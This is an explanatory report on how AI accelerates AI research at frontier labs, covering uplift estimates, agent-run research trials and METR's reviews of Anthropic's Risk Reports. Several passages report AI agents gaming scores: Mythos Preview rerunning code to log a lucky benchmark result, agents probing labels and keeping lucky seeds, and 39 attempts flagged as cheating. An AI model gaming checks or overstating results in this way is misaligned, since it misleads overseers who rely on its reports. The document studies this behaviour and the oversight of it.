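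Here a is AI-assisted coding, h is human work and σ is the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.25 makes r equal to −3. If coding rises to 2.8 times its old level and human work stays the same, output rises to only 1.24 times its old level. Unlimited coding would raise it to 1.26 times. This example assumes that coding and human work are equally important, but the result is close to the 30% increase in releases.

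AI research differs from app development, partly because an internal experiment can be useful without being released. But research also has slow steps, including waiting for experiments that need scarce chips.

### Greenblatt's chain from engineering to progress

In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt (2026) estimated at the start of April 2026 that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he raised his engineering estimate for Anthropic to about 1.75 and settled on about 1.2 for overall progress. These are an informed outsider's guesses, useful mostly for the reasoning that connects them, because a reader can disagree with one step and keep the rest.

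The table applies those steps using the constants from Redwood Research. Greenblatt gave no April figure for research labour as a whole, so the 1.45 is based on the assumption that research labour had the same relation to engineering as in his later estimate. The last column starts from the 4-fold figure in Anthropic's poll.

| Step | What it assumes | April 2026 | With Mythos Preview | If the 4-fold figure were right |
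|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | AI is worth as much as working this much faster | 1.6 | 1.75 | |
| All research labour | AI helps less with the rest of the work | 1.45 | 1.55 | 4 |
| Research output | Chips for experiments limit what faster people can do | 1.23 | 1.27 | 2.15 |
| Overall progress | A third of progress comes from larger training runs | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.75 |

The first step already discounts the extra low-value work and sloppier code that come with AI. Greenblatt thinks people would report something like 3 to 20 times if asked how much longer their current work would take without AI. The second step allows for work outside engineering, such as choosing and interpreting experiments.

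In the third step, research output is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles the output, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only about 1.46. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. Across that range, overall progress is 1.09 to 1.24 times the pace without AI if the labour figure is 1.55, and 1.3 to 2.1 times if it is 4.

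This step may also understate AI's effect, because it holds computing power fixed. Agents that make experiments more efficient let researchers do more with the same chips, as AlphaEvolve did on a small scale for Gemini's training. But agents can also waste computing power on experiments that a person wouldn't have bothered to run.

The last step is a weighted average. Two thirds of progress comes from better methods and speeds up with research, while the other third, from larger training runs, continues at its old pace. For the April estimate, the average is 2/3 × 1.23 + 1/3, or about 1.15. Greenblatt elsewhere puts the share from better methods at perhaps 60% or 80%, which would change the April result by at most about 0.03.

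Anthropic's own conversion from uplift to progress is far more conservative. According to Redwood Research, the company said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which would be about 40. With Greenblatt's constants, it would take only 5.3, and he thinks it would take about 8 in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. By his formula, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. He suspects that Anthropic may mean something different by "uplift". Anthropic treats a doubling as the sign of dramatic acceleration, so under its conversion, staff could become many times more productive before the company reached that threshold.

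### The case for a larger figure

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that Anthropic's code count alone implies a researcher uplift of more than 2. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that a line of code is worth as much now as it was then, and that AI helps only with code. In a common economic model called Cobb-Douglas, output is then the square root of code times the square root of everything else. With 8 times the code and the same amount of everything else, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

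The uplift depends little on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will use the time they save for other things. They could then produce 8 times the code only if coding had become far faster, which would free up a lot of time. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, they would spend 17% of their time on code, write it 23 times as fast, and have an uplift of 2.75. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend 83% of their time on code, write it less than five times as fast, and have an uplift of 2.9.

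With the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, coding would have to be about 270 times as fast under Kwa's model. The two elasticities don't describe exactly the same thing, but this result is hard to believe. Either human bottlenecks are weaker inside Anthropic than among GitHub developers, or many of the extra lines of code are worth less than the old ones.

The estimate depends much more on what share of their time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumed half because most people he asked found that reasonable. The same calculation gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%.

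Kwa discusses several other ways he could be wrong. AI may help less with code where mistakes are serious, which lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.83, his rough central value, gives about 4.4 times the code and an uplift of about 2. He doubts that longer code explains most of the growth, because lines per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in mid-2026, and Claude was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

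People may also write code that barely matters, or write more of it because it has become fun. Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2. His colleague Nate Rush gives them more weight, arguing that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times and the argument no longer holds. In Kwa's simplest model, that would make the uplift about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's 1.55 for research labour.

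Kwa's figure of 2.8 could be too low. It would rise to 3.2 if AI made the work outside coding just 1.3 times as fast, and the answers to Anthropic's poll suggest that AI helps with more than code. The 8-fold figure is also an average over a quarter in which output was probably still rising.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. Applying Greenblatt's last two steps to that figure would put overall progress at about 1.4 times its speed without AI. Someone who fully accepts Kwa's argument can therefore still agree with Anthropic that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress.

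Kwa doesn't find this reassuring, because computing power is growing at the same time. Using Greenblatt's exponents, but counting only research and not the gains from larger training runs, he calculates that AI would double research output at a researcher uplift of about 3.5. If Anthropic's computing power also grew 8-fold over the two years it took to reach that uplift, research would be moving about five times as fast, but only a factor of 2 would count as AI's contribution.

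## Research projects run by AI and judged by experts

Trials and surveys of uplift cover people who work with AI. They do not show whether an AI system could answer a research question well by itself, as it would have to in a development loop without people. No program can score the answer to an open question, so an expert in the field has to read it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central question of a finished research paper that was not yet public. That paper's authors then reviewed the agents' answers as they would conference submissions.

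### Two unpublished questions

The two papers were submissions to the 2026 NeurIPS conference, one of the main venues for machine learning. Because neither was public at the time, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them on the web. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach and helped decide how much computing power a serious attempt would need.

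One question, from researchers at AISI, was whether a language model's "persona" (its stable habits of behaviour) can be described as a position in a space of traits and controlled by changing the model's parameters. The other, from the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data merely look different, and that makes use of some feature specific to these models.

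Kirgis and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, agent software that works with models from different companies. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for chips, and open access to the web. It could start subagents, check its remaining budgets and send drafts to AI reviewing tools. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

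### Good engineering and two rejections

The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty chip setups, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their coauthors for predictions beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about error loops expected an agent to get stuck in one, but none did. The reviewers liked the literature surveys and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

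They still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1.

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought the agent had hand-picked its five traits. He also objected to the paper's main measure. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait, so a model that had only picked up the vocabulary would seem to have acquired the trait.

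Viet Nguyen objected mainly to the TabPFN paper's logic. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "proof by example". The agent then proposed an alarm that ignores the model's internals, but Nguyen considered it a copy of published methods. The alarm also did much worse on real changes in data than on artificial ones, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.76 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

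According to the logs, the personas agent set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches but stopped after five hours. The TabPFN agent gave up on six approaches in its first fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and never looked for a seventh, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

The agents were also warned repeatedly by a subagent that reviewed successive drafts, seeing only the finished PDF, and never recommended acceptance. Its final reviews included most of the human experts' main criticisms, but mixed in with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but no more interesting. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented results to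 get a better review.

### How much two cases can prove

The two rejections rule out near-certain success on questions like these, but they are compatible with a wide range of lower success rates. The coauthors' median forecast was a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true rate, agents would fail twice 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Even with a success rate of 78%, two failures would happen about one time in twenty.

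To check that the failures weren't specific to OpenClaw or Opus 4.8, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, with the same time limit and budget. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It did find and use a real dataset whose data had shifted, but its experiments were again too small, and it again reported a negative result without a new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues list these failings but give no review score for the rerun. The rerun makes it less likely that a fault in one model or one piece of software explains the failures, but the study still covers only two research questions.

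The design may also have put the agents at a disadvantage. The reviewers already had their own answers, knew that AI had written the papers, and were coauthors of the study. The study discloses that its core team includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents also had to hand in a paper even if they had found nothing, and the original authors had spent much longer on their work. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents left money unspent and the reviewers complained about the choice of experiments, not the number. This argument is fairly persuasive for the first two runs, but less so for the third, which ran out of money.

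The reviews and logs show that the agents ran hundreds of experiments and chose many of them badly. The scores of 2 and 1 don't distinguish this from being unable to run an experiment at all. The difference matters a lot to a company, because an agent that can run experiments could be very useful to a researcher who chooses them.

### How experts grade research

Conferences usually use blind review, so reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. This prevents prejudice against AI, and a few developers have used it to test their systems. Kirgis and colleagues mention AI Scientist-v2, which produced three papers for a 2025 workshop, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold. But generating papers is easy, so an acceptance means little unless the developer also discloses how many submissions failed. Blind reviewers may also have only a few hours and no special knowledge of the question.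 Kirgis and colleagues gave up blind review to get reviewers who had worked on the same problem for months.

Even good reviewers disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. Those two figures imply that each committee accepted about 25% of the papers. Two committees that each picked a quarter at random would disagree 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, compares the two rates:

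kappa = 1 − (actual disagreement / disagreement by chance) = 1 − 0.25/0.375 ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 0 means that the judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. One acceptance or rejection of a middling paper is therefore weak evidence. Only one expert reviewed each of the agents' papers, so nobody can calculate a kappa for them, though verdicts on papers this poor probably depend less on luck.

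A rubric makes reviews easier to compare because every reviewer answers the same questions. The NeurIPS form used here has separate ratings for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and the personas paper got 3 out of 4 for originality but 1 for clarity. Reviewers still have to judge for themselves which fault is fatal. The agents' reviewing subagent also had a NeurIPS template.

AI judges would be much cheaper than experts, but their reliability varies considerably by task. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also cites evidence that AI reviews concentrate on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test whether their AI reviewers recognise good work, because both papers were bad and even a reviewer that rejects everything would have judged them correctly.

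### Reading the record

Experts can also read the transcript of everything an agent did. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, and the researchers who had created the task read the transcript. According to Anthropic, they saw the model test hypotheses and fix failed experiments, and they thought some of its discoveries required a real understanding of algorithms.

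The model missed the fifth insight and did not complete the whole task. Anthropic attributes this partly to the model's weak research judgement and partly to a tight time limit, so it is unclear how much the model would have achieved with more time. The comparison with humans is also loose, because nobody timed a person finding these insights and the time estimate comes from people who worked on a simplified version. The task was also well defined and gave quick, clear feedback, which is unusual in AI research and suits AI particularly well.

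Reading transcripts can also reveal that a better final figure isn't real progress. In another case, a user asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After it had finished, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning the same code to try to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58.

During the first weeks of internal use, some Anthropic staff claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

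### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Expert ratings are least reliable when there are no results to judge. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote research ideas or reviewed them blind. The reviewers rated an AI system's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas, though slightly less feasible.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of the ideas. They randomly assigned each researcher one idea within their preferred topics, without saying whether a person or an AI had written it. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and wrote short papers, and 58 experts reviewed the results blind.

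| Rating, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas started with higher scores than the human ideas on every rating and ended with lower ones. Their scores clearly fell further, but it is uncertain whether they really ended up worse, because the final differences aren't statistically significant when each idea counts once. Most become significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but several reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence.

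Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Afterwards they could see that the method barely beat a simple alternative, or that the comparison with earlier methods was poor. AI ideas also tended to include expensive studies. Reviewers were impressed by one idea's plan to have native speakers rate a model's answers, but the researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead. Researchers replaced human studies in this way for six AI ideas and for none of the ideas written by people. Excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

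For most ratings, the scores for a written idea correlated only weakly with the scores for the finished project, so a panel's opinion of an idea poorly predicted how the project would turn out. Si and colleagues used only ideas for new ways of prompting models, which are quick to try. There is little reason to expect experts to predict better when a project takes a year, but nobody has tested this.

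### A weak teacher and a strong student

If software can measure success, an agent can test its ideas without waiting for an expert to judge them. Two projects at Anthropic took this approach to problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as people may someday have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The measure was "performance gap recovered":

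(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the student instead trains on the teacher's labels and reaches 75%, it has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. The agents were also free to invent new methods.

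The agents exploited being able to submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained many copies of a model with different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed their prediction for a single example and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks. The best method also worked on maths and coding problems, but another worked only on maths. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

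### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

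Each method was tested on three to five benchmarks, and its score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed on each one. With two benchmarks, for example, closing 0.9 of the gap on one and 0.4 on the other would give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If a method closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, its score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

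The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, their top methods also beat the untrained model on a previously unseen benchmark. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

For seven of the failures, 28 safety researchers also proposed 30 ideas in total, with up to eight hours for each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

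Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw any results and couldn't improve their ideas. The AI score is also the best of about 150, which favours lucky methods. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. In the deception results, the choice of comparison matters a lot. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. But it also reports that the best AI method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed roughly 65% to 70% of the gap.

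The two projects had different results on whether agents need human direction. Wen and colleagues got much better results when they gave each agent a different broad starting direction. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that didn't, and the two groups performed about equally well. However, all the agents began by surveying the literature, so even those not given a human idea could draw on many from published work.

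In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is a small example of a model helping to train a stronger one, though the test covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was working on.

### Choosing the problem

Claude Opus 4.8 outscored 28 researchers in Chen and colleagues' study and wrote both papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected. The studies set different kinds of problems, which probably explains much of the difference in results. An agent with poor judgement can still succeed if every attempt quickly produces a score, because it can make 150 attempts and keep the best. In the shadow evaluations, a failed experiment could mean that the idea was wrong or that the test was too weak, and the agents had to work out which.

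Wen and colleagues question whether research needs taste if trying a wide variety of ideas gives the same results. Trying many ideas may be enough once there is a reliable score that is easy to obtain, but in both Anthropic projects, people chose the problem and decided how to score it. Wen and colleagues also patched their tests to prevent cheating, but the agents still found new ways to cheat. The researchers expect the main bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing such tests, something models did poorly in METR's newer tasks.

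Mistakes are also harder to find without a score. A trick that exploits one benchmark will often fail on a new one, which exposes it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that research that depends on judgement can contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Experts could see the faults in the agents' two papers, but better agents may write papers whose faults are as hard to spot as those in Si and colleagues' AI ideas, which appeared only after somebody had spent about a hundred hours on each idea.

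Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores. If it is mostly improving scores, agents could speed up the development loop considerably even if they still can't write a good paper.

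## Outside reviews of a company's own risk report

Experts can also judge a company's claims about its own models. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that its models are below some level of danger, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR reads the argument, asks for the supporting evidence, and decides whether that evidence is good enough, mostly without testing the models itself. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early example. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report.

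METR published two reviews on automated research in 2026. In May it rejected Anthropic's argument but accepted its conclusion. In November it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning threshold.

### Information, rigour and agreement

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the May review, covers a report from February 2026. METR asks three things about each major claim:

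- Adequacy of information: does Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or does it leave ambiguities that it could easily clear up?
- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic as confident as the evidence allows?
- Agreement: does METR believe the claim, whether because of this evidence or because of something else?

METR also grades each problem it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the key conclusion, and a critical issue would probably lead METR to reject that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in February's report, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. METR accepted the conclusion based on outside evidence, so no flaw in Anthropic's argument could count as critical. METR says that without that evidence it would have asked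 for much more information, and might then have called some of the issues critical.

### Anthropic's argument in February

Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its argument had three steps. First, automated research could be dangerous in many fields, but Anthropic understands AI research best and uses it as an early proxy for the others. Second, Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research or come very close to doing so. Third, the risk is low for now as long as a model can't do that.

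The table gives METR's verdicts from an updated version of the May review, which assumes some corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
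| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| It would still be very low if all AI developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

METR therefore believed the premise about Opus 4.6 and the conclusion about risk, but wasn't sure that one followed from the other.

### The survey of 16 staff

Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level (L4) researcher at Anthropic within three months, assuming modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

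Five of the 16 participants chose something else. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 participants put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. Nobody could have found the error from the published summary. In the original version of its review, the version it recommends to readers, METR counted the error as a significant issue.

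The choice of answers is a bigger problem. All 16 people would have ticked the same box whether they thought the chance that the model could replace a junior researcher was 1% or 45%. A company can't use such a question to show that a risk is very low. METR proposed adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

METR treated the small sample as a minor issue. It does leave considerable room for error. If 17% of staff disagreed with the rest, a random sample of 16 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. But a larger sample would only show more precisely how many people tick the box, and even a thousand responses could still mean anything from 0% to 50%.

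METR also thought that the survey's framing could lead respondents to understate what the model could do, though it didn't object to telling them the survey's purpose. Anthropic called it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told respondents that it was a main input on whether to rule ASL-4 in or out. ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4) is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards. The table with the crucial question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

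Anthropic's follow-ups could have pushed the result the same way, because an employee may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But even neutral follow-ups would have been one-sided, because people can misread a question in either direction and Anthropic went back only to those whose answers made the model look more capable.

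METR also doubted that the staff could answer the question well, however Anthropic worded it. Developers in METR's first productivity trial had misjudged AI's effect even on tasks they had just finished. Anthropic's question was harder, because staff had to forecast what a model could do with better software, and some of them may barely have used the model.

### Danger before full automation

METR's objection to the last step of the argument is more basic, and a better survey would not answer it. Suppose AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people still decided what to work on. AI would not have fully automated research, so the model would pass Anthropic's test. But progress could still speed up massively, and METR thinks this could create the same dangers Anthropic feared from full automation.

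Anthropic also needed to justify using AI research as a proxy for other fields, and it hadn't done so. METR thought the assumption was probably right. To support it, Anthropic could have compared models with human experts in several fields, or cited uplift trials in each. In fields where the models were very weak, ordinary test scores might be enough. METR did not look into this deeply because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It also did not review the report's separate sections on chemical and biological weapons.

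### Accepting the conclusion on other grounds

The argument was bad, but METR had other reasons to believe its conclusion that the risk was very low. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6. The public had also been using the model for months, and METR knew of no credible report that it had substantially automated any science relevant to catastrophic risk. Anthropic had privately shared further evidence, including an analysis of how staff used the model, capability index results and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this helpful but still needed the evidence from outside Anthropic to reach its conclusion.

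The lack of public reports is decent evidence, since many users would have been keen to announce that Opus 4.6 had automated their field. But nobody had this evidence in February, when Anthropic had to judge the model's risks, and nobody can have it for a model that only the company's own staff can use. Neither Anthropic's February argument nor METR's review of it covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used before its release.

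### The dispute over the July models

The next report did cover a model that outsiders couldn't try. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's report came out on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July, and disclosed an internal "Model 2" that the company had no plans to release.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) used an updated warning threshold for automated AI research. SiliconANGLE describes the threshold as progress at twice its pace before AI sped it up. Anthropic said it had not reached that point. Unlike a threshold based on replacing an entry-level researcher, this one can be met by acceleration that comes long before full automation, a possibility METR had found missing in February.

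*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic was less sure of its answer than before, partly because its best task tests had saturated. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up its research.

METR had much better access this time, including a private version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". KSL reports that METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

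These judgements fit together because a company should reach a warning threshold before its models become dangerous. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. If it had already crossed the threshold, both protections should have been in place. On the risk of catastrophe, METR's understanding even in October was that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, so the July models presumably couldn't either.

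*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report differed. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

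The public statement may well have been Anthropic's honest best guess. Suppose the central estimate was 1.9 and the uncertainty followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 (both figures are invented). The chance that the true value was above 2 would be about 37%, so "not yet" would be more likely right than wrong. But the public couldn't tell whether that chance was 37% or 1%, which the lowest answer in the staff survey had also left out.

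A 37% chance can also be high enough to act on. If extra safeguards would prevent a loss five times as large as the burden they impose, they are worth having once the chance that they are needed exceeds 20%. A company that waits to act until it has probably crossed its threshold is treating the threshold as a finding of fact, though it is meant as a warning.

Some of the disagreement could come from different baselines for "twice as fast". SiliconANGLE describes a comparison with an earlier pace, while Benzinga describes one with the pace Anthropic would have now without AI. If extra chips or staff also helped, progress could be twice as fast as before but less than twice as fast as it would be now without AI, so it would reach the threshold only under the first comparison. An outside reviewer can ask the company which comparison it means and whether it uses the same one in its threshold,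 evidence and conclusion.

### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy, but did not say whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

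METR's Ajeya Cotra had gone further than the review, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. But she based this on METR's later assessment, which describes the company in October. Anthropic could have been slightly below the threshold in July and above it by autumn, in which case its August statement was correct but soon out of date.

### Who controls the review

METR could compare the public and private versions only because Anthropic let it read both. No test of a released model would have revealed the difference. But a reviewer who depends on a company for access also relies on the company to choose the evidence, and may not know what else to ask for. For example, METR didn't get the full exchanges with the five survey respondents, although much of Anthropic's February argument depended on what those people had meant.

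Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's May review and could also veto its publication. It did neither, and METR said that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October, again under a veto that Anthropic didn't use. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the August report.

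For the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because Anthropic removed it.

An unused veto may still matter, because reviewers who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. METR doesn't seem to have held back much in its reviews, but outsiders can't compare them with what it would have written with full independence. Someone other than the company's management could commission the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint members of the company's board, has the authority to request an outside review of a Risk Report. It had not done so for the August report,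 according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Sixteen weeks later

Careful reviews are slow. METR officially began the first one on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered both versions on 27 April. By the time METR published them in May, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and released Opus 4.7.

The verdict on the models of 15 July came 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.5, and if it really was progressing at twice its old pace, it had made more progress than it used to make in seven months. Such a delay does little harm if the reviewer finds that a model was safe, but it does more if the reviewer finds that the company may have missed a warning, because the company has spent those months building with the model and its successors.

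METR had recommended in May that Anthropic also report measures that might show a change earlier, such as how efficiently it trains its models over time and how much it spends on different research inputs.

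## Eleven weeks of outside assessment inside Anthropic

METR's November review of the August Risk Report was part of a much larger project. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models and why, using internal data that almost nobody outside the company had seen. On 5 November, METR published its conclusions that Anthropic was probably making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version.

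### What METR asked and what it saw

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop it. METR explains in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the opening sections of METR's report, that a marked acceleration would have been a surprise. Research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power, so a company would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input to speed up.

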